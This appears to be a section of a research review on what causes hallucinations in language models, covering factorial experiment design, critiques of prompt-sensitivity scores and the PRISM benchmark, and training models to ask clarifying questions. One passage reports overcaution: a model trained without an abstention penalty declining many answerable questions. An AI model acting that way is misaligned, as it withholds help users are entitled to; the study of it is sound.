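In real use, a vague question, a distracting passage and a model trained to sound sure of itself can occur together. A factorial design can show whether these causes make each other worse, because it tests every combination of conditions on the same items. Studies that change one factor at a time, such as *The Dawn After the Dark*, can't show this interaction.

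Two versions of each question, two sets of passages and two trained copies of a model give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each question appears in all eight, so it serves as its own control.

### An invented example with two causes

Suppose an experiment with one model finds these error rates. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question | No distracting passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 18% |
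| Vague | 22% | 40% |

The vague question alone adds 12 percentage points and the passage alone adds 8. If the effects were additive, the error rate with both would be 30%. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction adds another 10 points.

The interaction is smaller if the effects multiply the odds of an error instead. Those odds start at 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The vague question multiplies them by 2.54 and the passage by 1.98, which gives predicted odds of about 0.56, or an error rate of about 36%. The actual rate is only 4 points higher. If the effects multiply the error rate itself, the prediction is 10% × 2.2 × 1.8 = 39.6%, and the interaction almost disappears.

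All three calculations are correct, so a claim that two causes interact means little without the scale. Percentage points are the most useful scale for deciding what to fix. In this example, making 100 vague questions clear prevents 12 errors when the passages are good and 22 when one is distracting. The choice of scale can also change the direction of the interaction. If the error rate with both faults were 33%, it would be higher than expected from adding the percentage-point effects but lower than expected from multiplying the odds ratios. The same ambiguity affects Ibrahim and colleagues' results for warmth training combined with false beliefs and emotional remarks.

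Estimating an interaction also requires more data than estimating a single effect, because the estimate combines the random error of four rates. With 300 items in each condition and independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point interaction would run from about 1 to 19 points. Using the same items in every condition should narrow the interval.

The number of combinations grows quickly as researchers add factors. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares retrieval systems that differ along eight dimensions, using a fractional factorial design, which tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. The researchers ran 167 of the 242 planned configurations. In one analysis, interactions between pairs of dimensions accounted for 43% of the variation. The figure was 55% before the researchers corrected their method, which had counted some variation twice.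 In an analysis of individual samples, the share was below 20%, probably because single results vary more randomly than averages do.

### Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to measure how far hallucinations are due to the prompt and how far to the model. They gave five open models the same test items in five kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question after worked examples, a question with instructions, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a "vague or misleading" prompt.

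Their first score describes one model across n prompts:

Prompt Sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |Hᵢ − H̄|

Hᵢ is the model's hallucination rate with prompt i, and H̄ is its average over all the prompts. If a model hallucinates 20% of the time with each of four prompts and 40% with the fifth, its average is 24% and its Prompt Sensitivity is (4 × 0.04 + 0.16) ÷ 5 = 0.064.

The second score fixes the prompt and compares m models:

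Model Variability = (1/m) × Σ |Hⱼ − H̄|

Here Hⱼ is the rate for model j, and H̄ is the average rate over the models. The researchers called a score high if it exceeded the median of the five models, which was 0.079 for Prompt Sensitivity and 0.057 for Model Variability.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Prompt Sensitivity | Model Variability | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
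| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed origin |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed origin |

The labels don't consistently follow from the scores. Mistral is below both medians, so by the researchers' rule it should be "unclassified". The formula for Model Variability gives one value per prompt, but the table has one per model, so these values must come from a different calculation. A median cut-off also labels about half the models "high", however small the differences between them, and a model's label could change if it were compared with a different set of models.

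Even correct scores would not identify causes. If all five models repeated the same misconception with every prompt, both scores would be zero, and the framework would class the errors as random noise even though they never varied. Absolute differences also don't show direction, so a model can stand out by making fewer errors than the others. DeepSeek, the "model-dominant" case, had the lowest hallucination rate of the five.

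Anh-Hoang and colleagues add a Joint Attribution Score for interactions between prompts and models. For each combination, they multiply its difference from that model's average by its difference from that prompt's average. They then average these products and divide by the standard deviations for prompts and models. A positive score is supposed to show that some combinations amplify hallucination.

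In a complete grid, however, the score cannot be negative. The main effects of prompts and models cancel out of the average, leaving only the mean square of the interaction. Take two models with error rates of 10% and 18% on a clear prompt, and 22% and 40% on a vague one. If the effects simply added, the second model's error rate on the vague prompt would be 30%, so the actual rate is 10 points higher. The average product is 6.25 (in squared percentage points), and it would be the same if the actual rate were 20%, or 10 points lower than the sum. The score can therefore show that an interaction exists but not whether it increases or reduces errors.

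The comparison between prompts is more informative, because the items and models stay the same. Vague prompts produced hallucinations 38.3% of the time, and step-by-step prompts 18.1%. But the published example of a vague prompt asks about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", so it tests whether a model agrees with a false belief. The step-by-step example includes the answer, "The capital is Bern". If the other prompts resemble these, the 20-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of missing information.

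The data also need checking. The paper reports hallucination rates for GPT-4, although its list of limitations says the researchers did not evaluate GPT-4. Llama 2's rate on TruthfulQA is 27.8% in one table and 31.2% in another.

### Separate test items for each kind of failure

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses different items to test four kinds of failure: missing knowledge, wrong or outdated knowledge, faulty reasoning, and failure to follow instructions. The benchmark has 9,448 items in total.

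The researchers tested missing knowledge with news from March to November 2025, invented entities and private information, which most of the models could not have learned in training. Reasoning items were meant to contain every fact needed to solve them. Instruction items set requirements such as a word limit or an output format. Two panels of 40 reviewers rejected items that were unclear or that mainly tested something else. In the end, 28% of the 33,334 candidates remained.

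Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3%. Reasoning was the worst category for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they define the hallucination rate as 100 minus the test score, so a reply that exceeds a word limit can count as a hallucination even if all its claims are true.

The researchers also compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with general instruction training and another with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

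| Kind of item | Base model | Instruction training | Mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 43.2 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Instructions | 35.3 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

The mathematics training reduced reasoning errors by 6 points and raised the other three error rates by 18 to 27 points. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between abilities. It could also be general damage from narrow fine-tuning, which they did not rule out by training a copy of the model on an equal amount of unrelated text. Instruction training raised reasoning errors by only 0.2 points. Changing the number of worked examples in the prompt made little difference to any category.

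PRISM's categories describe what an item is designed to test, which may not be the reason a model fails it. They also don't match the three causes one to one. The largest group of wrong-knowledge items, 571 of 1,933, comes from AmbigQA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions. If those items are still ambiguous, PRISM counts errors caused by vague wording as wrong knowledge. If the reviewers kept only clear versions, those items don't test vague wording. Because each group contains different questions, PRISM also can't show how a vague question and a distracting passage combine to cause errors.

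### How wording changes what a search finds

One cause can also act through another, when the wording of a question affects which passages are retrieved and those passages change the answer. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found signs of this in *Rethinking Hallucinations* when they paraphrased test items and reran the search for each version.

The researchers measured self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen versions of an item get the same multiple-choice answer. If nine of ten versions agree, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If eight agree and the other two share a different answer, it is 0.68. They called an item prompt-sensitive if its self-consistency was below 0.8, and sorted the remaining items into those the model consistently got right and those it consistently got wrong.

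Adding Wikipedia passages made more answers consistently right, but many items that the model had consistently got wrong became prompt-sensitive. Paraphrases of these prompt-sensitive items retrieved different documents more often than paraphrases of stable items did.

This association may not be causal, since a subject with many similar Wikipedia pages could make both the search and the answer unstable. The researchers also did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Their search tool, BM25, matches words, so it may be unusually sensitive to rewording. Still, removing words from a question would probably change the results at least as much as paraphrasing it does.

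A stronger test would pair each wording with the documents found by the other. As an invented example, suppose the error rates are:

| Question the model reads | Documents found by the clear question | Documents found by the vague question |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 16% |
| Vague | 18% | 30% |

The full effect of vagueness is 20 points. An experimenter who reused the documents retrieved for the clear question would measure only 8 points. The other 12 come from the worse documents that the vague question retrieves.

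Ganesh and colleagues also show why Prompt Sensitivity can miss large effects. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% of questions correctly however they shuffled the answer options, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Yet its answer changed on about 61% of the questions. A score based on hallucination rates would be close to zero, because new errors on some questions offset corrections on others. All 16 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

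### Whether raters discourage clarifying questions

Training can also make vague questions more likely to cause errors if it teaches a model to answer when it should ask for clarification. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models learn to do this because raters usually judge a single reply.

Suppose 100 raters see "When was this president born?", with 60 thinking of Washington and 40 of Lincoln. The reply "1732" satisfies 60 of them immediately, while "Which president do you mean?" satisfies nobody until the next turn, when the answer could satisfy all 100. Rating the whole conversation would credit the clarifying question for that later answer, much as hindsight feedback took later outcomes into account for the shopping assistant in *RLHS*.

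The researchers tested the idea with simulated users. They first taught three base models to ask clarifying questions, then used DPO to train them to ask better ones. In one version, an existing reward model, trained on ratings of single replies, ranked the questions. In another, the ranking depended on whether each simulated user got the right answer after replying to the question. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the accepted ones on AmbigQA (F1, in per cent).

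| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Taught to ask | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Questions ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Questions ranked by the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the answers they led to worked best for all three models. But both methods compared these questions only with one another, so the results don't show whether raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions.

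The simulated users may also have hinted at the right answer, which they knew, because the researchers discarded only replies that stated it outright. Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, which need no clarification, rose from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 with the best clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking helps a model recover answers in general, but hints from the simulated user could produce the same gain.

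Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than asking one. A version of Llama 2 trained to choose between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices in the same proportions.

Later studies show that rewards can push a model towards asking too much or too little. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a prompted model that could choose between answering, asking and giving several answers asked too often on AmbigQA. Training made it answer directly more often and concentrate its questions on ambiguous requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts made models either ask about everything or ask questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They improved the models' questions with a reward that depended on whether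 the request was ambiguous.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) varies the penalty for declining an answerable question. Without a penalty, the model did best on unanswerable questions, but it declined many answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave different results in different runs. In one run, after about 8,000 training conversations, the model stopped asking a second question. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of cases that required two or three.

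These experiments used designed rewards, so they show that training can discourage useful questions, but not that human raters discourage them. I found no later study that directly measures raters' choices. To test this, researchers could show raters the same direct answers and clarifying questions, and randomly assign each rater to judge either the first reply or the finished conversation.

### A design that crosses all three causes

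A search of arXiv for work from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that tests vague questions, distracting passages and style-based training in combination. One would be feasible with an open-weight model and about 1,000 questions.

Each question should have exactly two readings with different answers. One suitable question is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which could refer to Disney's 1967 film or its 2016 one. "When was this president born?" would be a poor item because it has dozens of readings. For example, 1843 is the birth year of Lincoln's son, not Lincoln, but it is also the birth year of President William McKinley. The researchers would choose the intended reading of each question at random so that the answer key doesn't favour the better-known one.

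The eight conditions would combine these choices:

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Includes the year of the film | Leaves out the year |
| Added passage | Unrelated text of the same length | The actors who voiced Baloo the bear in the two films |
| Training | Random preferences between assured and cautious answers | Consistent preference for the assured answer |

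Every prompt would also contain a passage that answers both readings, so the model always has sufficient context. This may make the ambiguity easier to notice than in ordinary use, so vagueness could have a larger effect in practice. People who haven't seen the answers should write the complete questions, so that the questions don't contain the kind of hints that may have inflated Huang and colleagues' results.

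Both copies would start from the same model and train on the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair would make the same claims at similar length and differ only in tone. The control copy would train on random preferences, which give it the same text and amount of training without a consistent reward for tone. Testing rewards for length or agreement would require further copies. Because single training runs can behave unusually, as the GRPO run did, the researchers should train each copy three times with different random seeds. Testing the six resulting models with four prompts and 1,000 items would take 24,000 conversations.

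The grader would record two things about each reply: whether it gives the user the intended answer, and whether it makes a claim that is false under every reading. For a user who meant the 1967 film, the scoring would look like this:

| First reply | Intended answer | False under every reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | Yes | No |
| Scarlett Johansson | No | No |
| Bill Murray (Baloo in 2016) | No | Yes |
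| Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016 | Yes | No |
| Which film do you mean? | Depends on the next reply | No |

If the model asks for the film's year, a fixed script supplies it and the grader scores the model's next reply. The script contains nothing else about the film, so it can't hint at the answer. If the model asks about something irrelevant, the script replies that the user doesn't know. A clarifying question counts as needless if the prompt is already complete, and a refusal counts as an abstention.

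Published scoring rules often combine these outcomes. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives −2 for answering too early, −0.8 for a question that misses the gap, 0.8 for one that covers part of it and 1 for one that covers it all. *CLAM* (2022) reduces accuracy for needless questions, while *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalises wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout often succeeded but earned a lower reward because its conversations were long. Such totals are useful for training, but here the researchers should report each outcome separately, because a fall in needless questions can offset a rise in false answers in a single total.

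The main outcome would be the share of all conversations that end in a claim that is false under every reading of the prompt. The researchers would also report coverage, selective risk and the share of wrong answers without a hedge.

The analysis would start with the eight error rates and their differences in percentage points. For confidence intervals, the researchers would resample whole items, since replies to the same item are related, and also account for differences between training runs. A second analysis would use log-odds:

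log-odds of error = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂P + b₃T + b₄QP + b₅QT + b₆PT + b₇QPT + item + run

Q is 1 when the question is vague, P is 1 when the passage is distracting, and T is 1 when the training rewards assurance. Each is 0 otherwise. The coefficients b₄ to b₆ measure interactions between pairs of causes, and b₇ measures whether the training changes the interaction between the question and the passage. The final two terms allow for differences between items and between training runs.

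If the error rates match those in the first invented example and the answers are independent, testing 1,000 items would measure the interaction between question and passage to within about 5 points for one trained model. The three-way interaction is the difference in that interaction between two trained models, and it would be uncertain by about 7 points. Detecting a smaller one would require more items, unless the shared difficulty of the questions narrows the intervals.

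The experiment would also cover errors caused by a worse search if it added conditions that swap the retrieved documents between the two wordings, as in the second invented example.
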